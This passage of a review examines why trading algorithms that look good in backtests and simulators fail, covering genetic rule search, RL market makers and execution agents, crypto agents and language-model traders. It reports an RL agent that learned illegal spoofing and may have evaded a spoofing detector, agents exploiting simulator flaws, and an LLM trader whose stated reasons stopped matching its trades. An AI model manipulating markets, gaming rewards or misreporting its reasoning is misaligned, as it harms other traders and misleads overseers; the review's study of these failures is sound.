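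They found little sign of a sudden drop in profits at the end of the sample, except in one study of moving-average rules and filter rules (which buy after a rise of a set percentage from a recent low). They concluded that the profits of the 1970s and 1980s were genuine. Profits from simple, widely known rules had disappeared by the early 1990s, while profits from less-studied rules had declined but probably not disappeared. This fits economist Andrew Lo's adaptive markets hypothesis, according to which competition gradually erodes trading opportunities, and complex ones more slowly than simple ones.

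The failure to find a sudden break in the genetic rules' returns is weak evidence that they faded gradually, because the returns vary so much. The dollar–mark rules had a monthly standard deviation of about 3.5%, or 12% a year. The standard error of their average annual return is about 3.1 points over fifteen years and 3.8 points over a later ten-year period. Even if the true return had dropped suddenly from 6% to zero, a test would usually miss the drop, because the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of 4.9 points. The 1981–95 test itself is stronger evidence that the rules' profits were real.

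Stock-market research has the same problem on a larger scale. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 published predictors of share returns. Portfolios based on them earned 26% less after the original sample ended, and 58% less after publication. On those averages, a predictor that earned 10% a year in the original study would earn 7.4% between the end of the sample and publication, and 4.2% afterward. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of searching the data for patterns. They attribute the further 32 points, the larger part of the decline, to investors who read the research and traded on it.

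*Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen, 2023) disputes the view that most published factors (characteristics of shares said to predict returns) are statistical accidents. It finds that the majority replicate and also work in new data from 93 countries. Their returns may still have fallen a lot, since a predictor can lose half its return and still be real. The finding may not carry over to rules found by genetic search, because a formula bred from random pieces lacks the economic argument that published factors usually have.

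If patterns fade, a trader can try to keep finding new ones. Neely and Weller (2013), in *Lessons from the evolution of foreign exchange trading strategies*, simulated a trader who used backtests to choose among currency rules and other investments. The resulting portfolios did better than rules that never changed. The simulation used historical data, and the strategy depends on new patterns lasting long enough to be worth finding.

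### A formula that kept predicting and lost money

Many newer searches score formulas by how well they rank shares and leave profit to a later step. Li, Liu and Liu (2026), in *AI Trading's Alpha Singularity*, ran such a genetic search on the CSI 1000, an index of smaller Chinese companies. They trained on data from October 2014 to December 2019 and held out 91 trading days from January to May 2026. They measured each formula's fitness by its average daily rank correlation, which is how closely its ranking of the shares matched their ranking by subsequent return.

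The search returned 30 versions of one formula, (volume + high) / *c*, where "high" is the day's highest price and *c* is a negative constant. Changing *c* rescales the scores but doesn't change the shares' ranking, so all 30 formulas amount to the same bet. A share's daily volume is normally a far larger number than its price, so the bet is essentially on shares that trade little.

The search scored formulas by rank correlation. This formula's was 0.038 in training and 0.037 in the holdout, six years later, so by that measure it generalised almost perfectly. But a simulated portfolio that bought the top tenth of shares and shorted the bottom tenth had a Sharpe ratio of −1.74 after costs.

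This can happen because rank correlation depends on the order of returns, not their size. Suppose ten high-scoring shares each gain 0.5%, while nine of ten low-scoring shares lose 1% and the other gains 20%. The high-scoring shares beat nine of the ten low-scoring ones, and the rank correlation is about +0.78. Yet the low-scoring group gains 1.1% on average, so buying the high-scoring group and shorting the low-scoring one loses 0.6% before costs. The holdout results seem consistent with this, since the average returns mostly ran in the wrong order when Li and colleagues sorted the shares into ten groups by score. Heavily traded shares could plausibly include a few with very large gains.

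Timing can have the same effect. An average of daily correlations gives every day equal weight, but a portfolio can lose months of small gains in a few days of large price moves. Neely and colleagues had noticed the reverse in currencies, where a rule can forecast badly most of the time and still profit by holding the right position during the large moves.

The proxy reward held up on new data but the portfolio lost money, so this was not ordinary overfitting. The loss could still be bad luck, because 91 days is very little data and the 95% confidence interval for the portfolio's Sharpe ratio runs from about −5.3 to +2.1.

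Li and colleagues also tested a reinforcement learning search, in which PPO builds formulas piece by piece and is rewarded for how well they correlate with returns in the training data. Across three random seeds with identical settings, the holdout Sharpe ratios ranged from −3.06 to +1.33 and averaged −0.76. The seed that scored +1.33 had a negative rank correlation in the holdout, so its portfolio made money even though its ranking of shares was, on average, slightly backwards. The spread across seeds may be due as much to the short holdout as to the method, since the Sharpe ratios of strategies with no skill would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 over 91 days.

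Both searches were baselines for Agora, a system built by the authors' company, Panda AI. In Agora, language-model agents revise the scoring method along with the formulas. Its Sharpe ratio was +1.87, from a single run. The authors had reason to want the baselines to lose, and they gave the genetic search half the population and half the generations of the reference version. They disclose most of the weaknesses, including that the difference on the holdout between Agora and the reinforcement learning search's best seed is not statistically significant.

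## Market-making and execution agents in simulated markets

The evolved index and currency rules mostly traded a few times a year, so daily prices were enough to test them. An agent that places orders every few seconds needs a much more detailed simulation, because its profit depends on which of its orders are filled and at what price. The agent can learn to exploit mistakes in that simulation.

A market-making or execution agent trained in simulation can fail in live trading because of its reward, its simulator or its data. With the wrong reward, it behaves badly even in a perfect simulation. A faulty simulator produces artefacts, and too little data leads to overfitting. The usual test runs the agent on later days in the same simulator. This mainly detects overfitting, because a simulator that fills orders too easily does so in both training and testing.

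### The order book

Electronic exchanges match buyers with sellers through a limit order book, a list of all the orders waiting to trade. A limit order names a price and a quantity, and waits until someone accepts it or the trader cancels it. Orders at the same price usually trade first come, first served. A market order names no price and trades at once with the best orders waiting. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution*, give an example of a book, whose best three levels on each side are:

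| Sell orders: price | Shares | Buy orders: price | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$29.11 | 200 | \$29.01 | 100 |
| \$29.12 | 100 | \$29.00 | 300 |
| \$29.13 | 1,000 | \$28.99 | 800 |

The highest buying price, \$29.01, is the best bid, and the lowest selling price, \$29.11, is the best ask. The ten-cent gap between them is the spread, and its midpoint, \$29.06, is the mid-price. A market order to sell 500 shares fills the first two buy orders and part of the third, at an average price of \$29.00, six cents below the mid-price.

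A market maker continuously offers both to buy and to sell. If it buys 100 shares at \$29.01 and sells them at \$29.11, it earns the spread of \$0.10 per share, or \$10 in total. But if only one of its orders trades, it is left with an inventory of shares (or a short position) that can lose money when the price moves.

An execution agent has to buy or sell a fixed, usually large quantity within a set time at the lowest possible cost. Selling everything at once pushes the price down, but selling slowly risks the market falling before the agent finishes.

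### What a replay leaves out

The simplest way to simulate a market is to replay its recorded orders and insert the agent's own. A crude simulator fills every order at the best quoted price, regardless of the order's size. Suppose that the recorded best bid rises to \$29.13 a minute after the order book above, and that an agent has learned to predict such rises. In this simulator, the agent buys 1,000 shares at \$29.11, sells them at \$29.13 and earns \$20.

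In the actual book, only 200 shares were on sale at \$29.11, so buying 1,000 would have cost an average of \$29.125 each. If the later book held buy orders for 100 shares at \$29.13, 300 at \$29.12 and 800 at \$29.11, selling 1,000 would have brought in an average of \$29.115 each, and the agent would have lost \$10.

The agent's prediction was right, and trading on it would have been profitable for small orders. An order of 200 or 300 shares would have made \$3, and one of 500 would have broken even. But the crude simulator adds \$2 to the reward for every extra 100 shares, so training pushes the agent towards orders so large that they would lose money in a real market.

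A developer can remove this error by charging the agent the price at each level of the order book that its order uses up. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) calls this direct impact and notes that recorded order books are enough to model it. Indirect impact comes from other traders adjusting to the agent's behaviour. Recorded order books are not enough to model it, because the recorded traders never saw the agent's orders. *Get Real* (Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues, 2019) states that an agent's orders set off activity that typically moves prices against the agent. In the example, some sellers might raise their prices once they noticed the purchase. Yet the 2025 paper finds that many reinforcement learning studies model only direct impact or leave out impact altogether.

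A simulator also has to decide whether each limit order would have traded. DeLise (2024), in *The Negative Drift of a Limit Order Fill*, criticises models that fill limit orders at random, regardless of how the price moves. Prices move in ticks, the smallest steps the exchange allows. A one-tick fall always fills a buy order waiting at the best bid, but a rise may leave it unfilled. Suppose rises and falls are equally likely, and an agent's buy order trades in every fall but in only a quarter of rises. Four fifths of its fills then come with a fall, and the mid-price moves against the agent by an average of 0.6 ticks per fill. With a one-tick spread, the agent buys half a tick below the mid-price, so it loses an average of 0.1 ticks per fill. A simulator with random fills would instead record an average gain of half a tick per fill.

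DeLise measured this drift by running a simple market maker on ten-year US Treasury futures in a trading platform's simulator, using current prices but no real money. The drift was substantial and consistent. When he applied more realistic assumptions to market-making strategies from the literature, their simulated profits turned into losses.

An order's place in the queue also affects its results. *The Market Maker's Dilemma* (2025) found much better results for orders that traded from the front tenth of a long queue than for those in the last quarter. In short queues, position made little difference. A simulator that puts the agent too near the front will therefore overstate its profit.

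### A market maker that bet on prices

In *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Spooner, Savani and colleagues replayed eight months of 2010 order books for ten shares on five European exchanges. Their agent chose how far from the mid-price to place one buy order and one sell order, or used a market order to reduce its inventory. They trained it on about 120 days and tested it on 40 later days of historical data.

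The natural reward was the agent's profit at each step:

$$R_t = E_t + I_t\,\Delta m_t$$

$E_t$ is what the agent earned by trading at better prices than the mid-price, $I_t$ is its inventory, and $\Delta m_t$ is the change in the mid-price. A market maker is supposed to make its money from the first term. But the second term could be much larger, and agents trained on plain profit came to hold large, one-sided inventories, which amounted to bets on the direction of prices.

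These bets involved little forecasting. The basic agent's only inputs were its own inventory and the distances of its quotes, so it could not respond to recent price moves. It trained for 1,000 simulated days drawn from about 120 recorded days, so if a share happened to rise over those months, training would have repeatedly rewarded the agent for holding it.

Spooner and colleagues changed the reward so that the agent kept only part of its gains from inventory but bore all the losses:

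$$R_t = E_t + I_t\,\Delta m_t - \max(0,\; \eta\, I_t\,\Delta m_t)$$

They set the damping factor $\eta$ to 0.6 in their main comparison. An agent holding 5,000 shares would receive a reward of 40 instead of 100 for a two-cent rise, and would still lose 100 for a two-cent fall. If rises and falls are equally likely, its average reward for holding the shares is −30. To break even on moves of equal size, it would have to guess the direction correctly about 71% of the time.

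On HSBC shares, the agent began to switch to small, balanced inventories at a damping factor of about 0.1. Damping also made daily profits less variable on all ten shares. With damping, the HSBC agent went from an average daily loss of 12.5 (standard deviation 155) to an average daily profit of 13.9 (standard deviation 10.6), which Spooner and colleagues measured in units of 10,000 average spreads.

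Average profit rose on only five of the ten shares. On Santander it fell from 39.6 to 5.8, although the higher figure is less than one standard error from zero over 40 days. Damping gains and losses equally made the basic agent's problems worse, which makes sense because it leaves a fair bet fair but makes large losses count for less.

The study is mainly an example of a wrong reward, because the designers also cared about the risk of holding inventory and plain profit did not include it. The rewards from inventory also varied so much that learning became unstable. On five of the shares, the agent trained on plain profit earned less on average than the one trained with damping, even though profit was all it was trained to maximize.

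The study provides less evidence about whether the agents would have made money in a real market. Their orders could not move the replayed prices, though Spooner and colleagues considered this limitation negligible because the orders were small compared with total trading. They also had to guess the agent's place in each queue, because the data did not show which waiting orders traders had cancelled. They assumed that cancellations were spread evenly along the queue. They left fees and communication delays to later work.

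### Manipulation in a simulated market

A simulation can include other traders' reactions by replacing the replay of past data with a market of programmed traders. Prices then respond to the agent, but the agent can also exploit the way those traders respond.

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) placed a learning agent among about a thousand programmed traders. Its reward was profit minus a small charge for each message to the exchange. Nothing in the training steered it towards manipulation, but it learned a form of spoofing, the practice of placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they trade. Spoofing can create a false impression of demand and is illegal in the US. The agent's profit came mostly from high-frequency traders that predicted prices from the order book.

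In the main comparison, the agent averaged \$61,764 per simulated day, with rare but very large losses. A version that could not cancel orders averaged \$405. Byrd trained a neural network to identify spoofing, using the actions of a deliberately manipulative program. On a scale from 0 to 1, this detector gave the unrestricted agent an average score of 0.76 and the restricted agent a score of almost zero.

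To address this, Byrd used the detector to guide the agent in one of two ways. The first method reduced the reward for a profitable trade when the detector score was high. The second scored each possible action in advance and made suspicious ones less likely. Agents averaged \$19,987 a day with the first method and \$21,871 with the second, and their detector scores fell to 0.07 and 0.04.

The guided agents may well have continued to manipulate the market. They earned about fifty times as much as the restricted agent. The traders that read the order book lost an average of \$84,000 to \$86,000 a day when a guided agent was present, compared with about \$1,800 with the restricted one. Byrd attributes the higher profits to the guided agents' wider choice of actions, but they could also have come from misleading the same traders in ways the detector missed. Byrd acknowledges that the guidance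 can only inhibit behaviour that the detector recognises.

This is the clearest case of a wrong reward, because the agent was rewarded for profit alone, while the designer also wanted lawful trading. More data would not have helped, and the agent remained profitable on simulated days after training. The simulator may have exaggerated those profits, because its traders followed fixed rules, while real traders might learn to ignore misleading orders. Spoofing also occurs in real markets. Byrd cites research that found it profitable, as well as a record \$920 million settlement with the US futures regulator in 2020.

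### Execution agents with too little data

Zhang, Duan and colleagues tested execution agents on the 100 most heavily traded Chinese shares. Each agent had 30 minutes to sell 0.5% of the previous day's trading volume, and placed new orders every minute. The researchers used simulations on historical order books to train the agents on data from April to June 2022, tune them on July and test them on August.

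They measured cost as the shortfall from the average market price over the half hour, in basis points (hundredths of a per cent). On a \$1 million sale, one basis point is \$100, and a negative cost means the agent sold above the average price. The table shows averages over five random seeds. DQN learns the value of each action, and CASH and CATE are the researchers' own additions.

| Agent | Training cost | Test cost | Gap |
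|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned DQN | 2.0 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Tuned PPO | −1.0 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Tuned PPO with CASH | −4.7 | −4.6 | 0.1 |
| Tuned PPO with CATE | −5.0 | −4.9 | 0.1 |

The researchers reimplemented six earlier designs, whose costs were 2.1 to 16.8 basis points higher in the test than in training. The method with the largest gap had learned from a teacher with access to future prices. Its cost rose from −4.9 in training to 11.9 in the test. All six still beat selling in equal instalments, which cost 14.1, so overfitting had reduced their advantage without eliminating it.

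Zhang, Duan and colleagues blame the combination of few price histories and many inputs. The researchers prove that in the worst case, the number of market samples needed to estimate action values accurately grows at least as fast as

$$\frac{|C|\,\log(|C|/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\epsilon^2}$$

$|C|$ is the number of market situations that the agent can tell apart, $\epsilon$ is the permitted error, $\delta$ is the permitted chance of exceeding that error, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which the agent discounts the next step's reward. Adding a yes-or-no indicator to the inputs can double $|C|$, and doubling $|C|$ slightly more than doubles this bound.

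In one experiment, artificial prices followed a random walk with a trend, and the agent used the last 30 price changes to decide how to spread its sales over the next 30 steps. With fewer training samples, the standard agent's reward rose in training but fell on new prices. It was 1.86 in training and 1.83 on new prices with 100,000 samples, 2.54 and 1.60 with 10,000, and 4.03 and 1.41 with 1,000. In one of the memorised sequences, the agent sold nearly everything at the highest price. The reward and the rules of the market were the same throughout, so the gap widened because the agent had less data.

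Giving the agent less to memorise worked better than making the network smaller, which did not solve the problem. CASH first trains a network to predict a few broad features of future prices, such as trend and volatility, then gives the trading policy those predictions instead of raw market data. CATE learns which features to predict. With only 1,000 samples of artificial prices, the CASH agent scored 2.16 in training and 1.96 on new prices.

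Doubling the real training data from three months to six reduced the tuned DQN agent's gap only from 3.9 to 3.6 basis points, and its test cost rose slightly. The researchers conclude that adding data alone does not solve the problem, partly because older data reflects a different market. The result is consistent with their diagnosis, since cutting the gap by about two thirds in the artificial market took ten times as much data.

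The small gaps for CASH and CATE do not show that the simulator is accurate. It includes a three-second delay and limits on fills, but it assumes that the book recovers between the agent's orders. Chinese exchanges are open for four hours a day, so the agent sold roughly 4% of a typical half hour's volume, enough for other traders to notice. Some of the 4.9 basis points that the PPO agent with CATE gained over the average price may have come from unrealistically favorable fills, which would have raised its results in training and testing equally.

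### From simulators to real markets

In much recent work, researchers try to make simulators respond to the agent. *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (2025) studies execution agents in a simulated order book where the agent's trades affect the market. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains market makers in a multi-agent simulation, on the grounds that replaying historical data requires artificial fills and still misses other traders' responses.

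A responsive simulator can have its own artefacts. In *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026) estimate how often orders arrive, trade and disappear in each state of the book. They average the statistics for buying and selling, because any leftover difference would make simulated prices drift in one direction. An agent trained on such prices could profit just by holding the share. In an earlier simulator of this type, a large order had no effect on how the book behaved afterwards. Noble and colleagues added a lasting response, in which the price rises during a large purchase and then partly falls back.

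They also model the delay between sending an order and its arrival at the exchange. They cite research that found that races between traders reacting to the same signal account for about 20% of volume on major exchanges. In their simulator, whether a strategy is profitable depends heavily on such execution details. They checked the simulator by comparing its statistics with two years of recorded data. This is useful evidence, but it does not establish that an agent trained there would make money with real orders.

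Evidence of successful transfer to live markets is harder to find. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that an influential 2006 execution study, which used a year and a half of detailed Nasdaq order-book data, did not include live trading in its evaluation. The agents of Spooner, Byrd and Zhang also traded only in simulation. *OOM-RL* (2026) argues that simulated trading encourages models to exploit the assumption of free, frictionless trades, and proposes using the losses from real trading frictions as a training signal.

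Poor reporting makes simulated results harder to judge. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies of trading agents, most of them built on language models. Only 47 studies reported how the simulation executed orders, and the same number reported explicit transaction costs.

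## Deep reinforcement learning agents trading cryptocurrencies

Cryptocurrencies trade around the clock, so a few months of five-minute prices give a developer tens of thousands of observations to train a neural network. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading*, Gort, Liu and colleagues (2022) complained that researchers in this area often submit papers with overfitted backtests. They screened agents by their probability of backtest overfitting before a final test.

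The agents traded Bitcoin, Ether, Solana, Litecoin, Avalanche, Chainlink, Polygon, Near, Uniswap and Aave. The training data ran from 2 February to 30 April 2022, and the test data, also historical, ran from 1 May to 27 June. Every five minutes, an agent received as input its cash balance, its holdings, the ten prices and six indicators per coin, and chose how much of each coin to buy or sell. It could not go short. Its reward was the change in the value of its portfolio, minus a fee of 0.3% of the value traded. The simulation filled every order at the market price without slippage. As written, the equations subtract the fee from the reward but not from the agent's cash, so it is unclear whether the reported returns include the fee.

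### Screening the agents

Gort and colleagues trained agents with three algorithms: PPO, TD3 and SAC. TD3 and SAC learn a policy and also learn to estimate the value of actions. For each algorithm, they tried 50 of the 2,700 possible combinations of six settings, such as the learning rate and network size. Fifty random draws have a 92% chance of including at least one of the best 5% of combinations.

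They cut the training period into five equal parts. For each combination of settings, they trained an agent on three parts and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all ten possible test pairs. They then used the combination with the best average performance to retrain the agent on the whole training period. For comparison, they also chose PPO settings by the conventional methods of walk-forward validation, which tests on a single later stretch of the training period, and five-fold cross-validation, which holds out each fifth in turn.

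They estimated the probability of overfitting by applying Bailey and colleagues' method of repeated halving to the validation returns of the 50 combinations. They rejected any agent with an estimate of 10% or more. All five agents would have failed at Bailey and colleagues' threshold of 5%.

| Agent | Estimated probability of overfitting | Decision | Test return | Volatility, relative to equal weights |
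|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 8.0% | Accept | −35.0% | 48% |
| PPO, walk-forward | 17.5% | Reject | −49.4% | 67% |
| PPO, five-fold | 7.9% | Accept | −55.5% | 83% |
| TD3 | 9.6% | Accept | −59.1% | 84% |
| SAC | 21.3% | Reject | −59.5% | 90% |
| Equal weights in all ten coins | – | – | −47.8% | 100% |

A broad cryptocurrency market index fell 50.8%. Gort and colleagues conclude that less overfitted agents earned higher returns than more overfitted agents and both benchmarks. Only one of the three accepted agents did. The other two lost more than either benchmark and the rejected walk-forward agent. The two accepted PPO agents had almost identical overfitting estimates, but their returns differed by 20 percentage points.

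The estimates may also be unreliable because Gort and colleagues averaged each combination's returns over the ten validation sets before dividing the averages into halves. A day in the middle of the training period belongs to several of these sets, in the first part of some and the second part of others. If the researchers joined the parts in date order, the same price move could appear in both halves, which would make a lucky combination look consistent.

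### Less overfitted, or more cautious?

The test period contained two market crashes, so an agent could do well just by holding more cash. Volatility roughly measures how much each agent had at risk, and it ranks the five agents in the same order as their losses. A random ordering would do this once in 120 times. The overfitting estimates match the order of the losses much less closely, and a random ordering would match at least as well about 22% of the time.

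Even the best agent, PPO, lost more than a passive portfolio with the same volatility. The agent lost 35%, while a portfolio with 48% in the equal-weight portfolio and the rest in cash, rebalanced along the way, would have lost about 24% before fees. By the same calculation, the other four agents lost 15 to 18 percentage points more than passive portfolios matched to their volatility. The comparison is rough because volatility also depends on which coins an agent held and when it was in cash.

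The test also had look-ahead bias, which should have favoured the agents over the benchmarks. The agents had a rule to sell everything when an index of expected cryptocurrency volatility rose above 90.1. Gort and colleagues set that threshold to the index's average value during the two crashes in the test period, which nobody could have known on 1 May. Four of the five agents still lost more than the equal-weight portfolio.

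The test had 16,704 five-minute steps, but they all came from one 58-day fall in the market. Frequent prices help to measure volatility but do little to improve an estimate of average return, whose precision depends mainly on the length of the period. In a two-month rally, the agent with the least money at risk might well have come last, even with the same overfitting estimate.

### How a rising market produces apparent skill

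The opposite mistake is probably more common, because most tests cover periods when prices rose. Suppose an agent can only buy or hold cash, let $w_t$ be the share of its money invested on day $t$, and let $r_t$ be the market's return. Leaving out costs and compounding, its total reward over $T$ days is

$$\sum_t w_t r_t \;=\; T\,\bar{w}\,\bar{r} \;+\; \sum_t (w_t-\bar{w})(r_t-\bar{r})$$

where bars denote averages. The first term is what the agent earns from being in the market, and the second is what it earns from timing. If the market rose over the training period, the agent can increase the first term by investing more every day, whatever its inputs are. A neural network can learn this by shifting a single constant in its last layer. To increase the second term it has to find inputs that distinguish good days from bad ones.

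For example, suppose a coin rises by 0.3% a day on average in training, and its daily return typically differs from that average by 3%. An agent that is always invested earns 0.3% a day. An agent that invests only on the half of days it predicts will be above average earns the same training reward if 55% of its predictions are right. If the average return falls to −0.3% in the test, the first agent loses 0.3% a day and the second breaks even. If the coin instead keeps rising at the same rate, both agents also earn the same in the test, and the developer may credit the first with skill it doesn't have.

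Removing the information that an agent supposedly uses can show whether its returns depend on it. *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* (2026) describes a PPO agent that traded the shares of the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, on historical data for 2019–2023. A language model supplied it with signals from the news. Across 21 random seeds, the agent returned 195% on average. When the researchers replaced the news signals with neutral values, the same trained networks returned 191%. The agent beat buying and holding only during the 2020–2021 recovery, and it trailed a passive portfolio at every level of trading costs they tried. Most of its return came from the market's overall rise.

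Drawdown, the fall from a portfolio's peak to its later low, can also suggest that an agent is simply holding the market. In *Attention-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Portfolio Optimization* (2025), a PPO agent turned \$1 into \$2.11 on S&P 500 data from 2020 to 2025, while buying and holding turned it into \$1.94, about 85% of the agent's profit. A tuned version did somewhat better, but its worst drawdown was 37.8%, the same as for buying and holding, so it probably stayed fully invested through the worst of the fall.

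The choice of assets can inflate an agent's test results. *The Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Finance* (2024) criticises studies that test agents on successful companies such as Apple and leave out ones that went bankrupt, an error known as survivorship bias. An agent that has learned only to stay invested will look skilled on shares chosen because they had done well.

### Signals that predicted returns and a policy that failed

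Agents can also have useful inputs and still trade badly. Yang (*When Valid Signals Fail*, 2026) gave a PPO agent numerical summaries of company news and tested it in two very different halves of 2025. The agent traded shares in 20 large US companies and SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. A language model read each day's articles and filings about a company and rated their sentiment, importance, novelty and how much they conflicted. A second language model proposed changes to the first model's prompt, and Yang kept the version whose ratings best matched how the shares' returns ranked.

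Yang trained four kinds of agent on data from 2023 and 2024. The first saw only prices and technical indicators. The second also saw the news ratings, the third also saw measures of the wider economy such as interest rates and expected volatility, and the fourth saw all of these. Yang used the first half of 2025, when US tariffs shook the market, as validation data, then fixed all the settings and ran the agents once on the calmer second half. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the Sharpe ratio across five seeds.

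| Agent's inputs | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prices only | 0.01 ± 0.62 | 0.81 ± 0.33 |
| Prices and news | −0.41 ± 0.69 | 1.00 ± 0.85 |
| Prices and economy | −0.01 ± 0.36 | 1.10 ± 0.70 |
| All three | −0.27 ± 0.28 | 1.04 ± 0.42 |

Yang's explanation is that news about individual companies is useful in calm markets but becomes noise during a shock that moves all shares together. This is plausible, and it would make the news ratings a proxy that failed when conditions changed, but the results can't establish it. None of the differences from the price-only agent in the first half was statistically significant, nor was the one Yang tested in the second half. Six months is also too short to measure a Sharpe ratio well, even without the variation across seeds.

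It is also doubtful that the signals predicted returns well. Yang chose the prompt on data from January 2025 and kept it after a check on February data, where the ratings' correlation with returns turned slightly negative and they got the direction right only 25% of the time. In the abstract, Yang reports correlations above 0.15 on held-out data, but the matching figures in the paper, 0.18 and 0.23, come from the 2023–2024 training period. Those figures are also ratios of the average daily correlation to its standard deviation. The average correlations were 0.03 and 0.04.

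The second half of 2025 is another example of how market direction can be mistaken for skill. SPY returned 11.9%, while the agents averaged between 11.3% and 16.0%, so three of the four seem to have beaten it. But SPY's Sharpe ratio was 1.76, higher than any agent's, and its worst drawdown was 5%, compared with 15% to 17% for the agents. Yang acknowledges that all the agents did worse than the fund and claims only to compare them with one another.

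A further check of trading costs used a single seed. With all the inputs and a cost of 0.1%, that seed had a Sharpe ratio of 0.67 in the first half of 2025. The five seeds in the main comparison averaged −0.27 with a standard deviation of 0.28, which would be impossible if one of them had scored 0.67, so the cost check probably used different agents.

### Seeds, costs and test periods in published studies

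An agent's returns can vary so much with the random seed that one training run is not enough to judge it. Djomo Goimba (2026), in *Seed Sensitivity and Risk Efficiency in PPO-Based Portfolio Allocation*, trained a PPO agent five times on five large US technology companies, changing only the seed. On later historical data, from July 2024 to March 2026, the five runs returned −11.4%, 10.1%, 35.5%, 74.3% and 132.6%. The average return was 48.2%, compared with 33.6% from holding equal amounts of each share, but the average Sharpe ratio was slightly lower, at 0.79 against 0.83.

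The agents' largest position averaged 96% of the portfolio, so much of the difference between runs may come from which company each agent favoured. In a rising sector, a lucky concentrated bet is hard to distinguish from skill. Djomo Goimba also reports that two other strategies, one based on momentum and one on minimising variance, had higher Sharpe ratios than the agents' average. These results are hard to interpret because both strategies reportedly held nearly equal amounts of every share, yet earned much more than the equal-weight portfolio.

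Five seeds are better than one, but still few. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cites research on Atari games in which comparing the averages of five runs, without allowing for error, showed false improvements more than half the time. Extra seeds also can't make up for a short trading test, because every seed faces the same prices.

The clearest counts of how often researchers take such precautions come from studies of language-model traders, which may not be typical of reinforcement learning. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) examined 75 papers with a trading test. Of these, 38 deducted no trading costs, 30 charged a flat rate and seven estimated costs from data. The median test lasted 12 months, and about a quarter of the papers that gave a length tested for six months or less. Twenty-three papers reported a number of trials, but 13 of them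 were counting repeat runs of one configuration with different seeds, usually three to five. Zhang sells research tools in this field and used language models to classify the papers, but released the classifications and supporting quotations for others to check.

A smaller review, *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026), found much the same. Eight of the ten eligible papers that used real market prices had no continuous test lasting a year or more, and seven of 14 papers reported assumed or actual costs. The review is more favourable on random variation, as 15 of 16 papers gave at least partial evidence on this, such as repeated runs or statistical tests.

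Bai and colleagues found that reinforcement learning studies most commonly assumed trading costs of 0.2–0.3%, in line with Gort and colleagues' fee. *Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making* (Hoque, Ferdaus and Hassan, 2025), a later review of 167 articles, reports that agents perform robustly in rising, falling and volatile markets. But its statistical check used artificial data built to reproduce patterns in the published results. If short tests or lucky seeds inflated those results, the artificial data will be inflated too.

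### The dispute over model size

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) argue in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* that using a smaller model to avoid overfitting can make return predictions worse. A model with more parameters than observations can usually fit its training data perfectly, noise included, so it is traditionally expected to do badly on new data. But they prove, under the assumptions of their theory, that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are compared with such models. They also report that large models did better at predicting the US stock market. The abstract of an earlier version of the paper credits the out-of-sample gains largely to the models' ability to predict recessions.

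The disputed models turn a few economic predictors into thousands of random nonlinear combinations, known as random Fourier features. A linear regression on these features forecasts the market's next return. In *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, Nagel (2025) accepts that the resulting strategy does well out-of-sample, even when each model trains on only 12 months of data. He calls the apparent virtue of complexity an illusion because he thinks the profit comes from something else.

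His argument begins with what such a regression computes. When there are many more features than months, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training data exactly. The standard solution picks the smallest, and the forecast becomes

$$\hat{r}(x) = \phi(x)^\top \Phi^\top (\Phi\Phi^\top)^{-1} r = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \omega_t(x)\, r_t$$

Here $x$ is the current value of the predictors, $\phi(x)$ is the list of features made from it, $\Phi$ contains the features for the $T$ training months, and $r$ contains those months' returns. The forecast is a weighted combination of 12 past returns, however many features there are. A month's weight $\omega_t$ depends on how similar its predictors were to today's.

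Economic predictors usually change slowly, so over 12 months the months most similar to today are mostly the most recent ones. Suppose the last three months returned −1%, 1% and 2%, and their weights are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The forecast is +0.9%, and the strategy buys because prices have been rising, which makes it a momentum strategy. When the predictors have been volatile, even recent months differ from today, so the weights shrink and the strategy takes smaller positions. Nagel concludes that the large model amounts to momentum trading with smaller bets in volatile times, which happened to work well in the historical data.

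To test this, he applied the method to artificial data in which returns tended to reverse. A model that learned from its training data should have bet on reversals, but this one built the same momentum strategy as before and performed poorly.

In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Malamud and Kelly (2025) reply that recent challenges have little bearing on the theory or the empirical findings. They stress the difference between nominal complexity (roughly, how many parameters a model has) and effective complexity (roughly, how flexibly it behaves). They also discuss how complex models learn from small samples and what limits that learning.

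The two sides may disagree more about the source of the profits than about the forecasts. Nagel's result does not refute the theorem. A model with thousands of parameters could avoid overfitting because it behaves like a simple momentum rule, but its good backtest would then be evidence for momentum rather than for the model's ability to find patterns. The strategy's success in recessions is ambiguous in the same way, since a momentum rule also tends to cut its holdings once prices have started to fall. If Nagel is right, the strategy's out-of-sample profits were real but would last only as long as momentum did.

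## Language models trained on market returns

A trading agent built on a language model can write down its reasons before it names a trade, so researchers can check whether the reasons match the news and whether the trade follows from them. In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained such an agent with market returns as the reward. Its profits on later Chinese data rose, but its stated reasons no longer matched the news or its trades. They called this reward hacking and tried to prevent it by making the reward also depend on the reasoning.

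### Returns as the only reward

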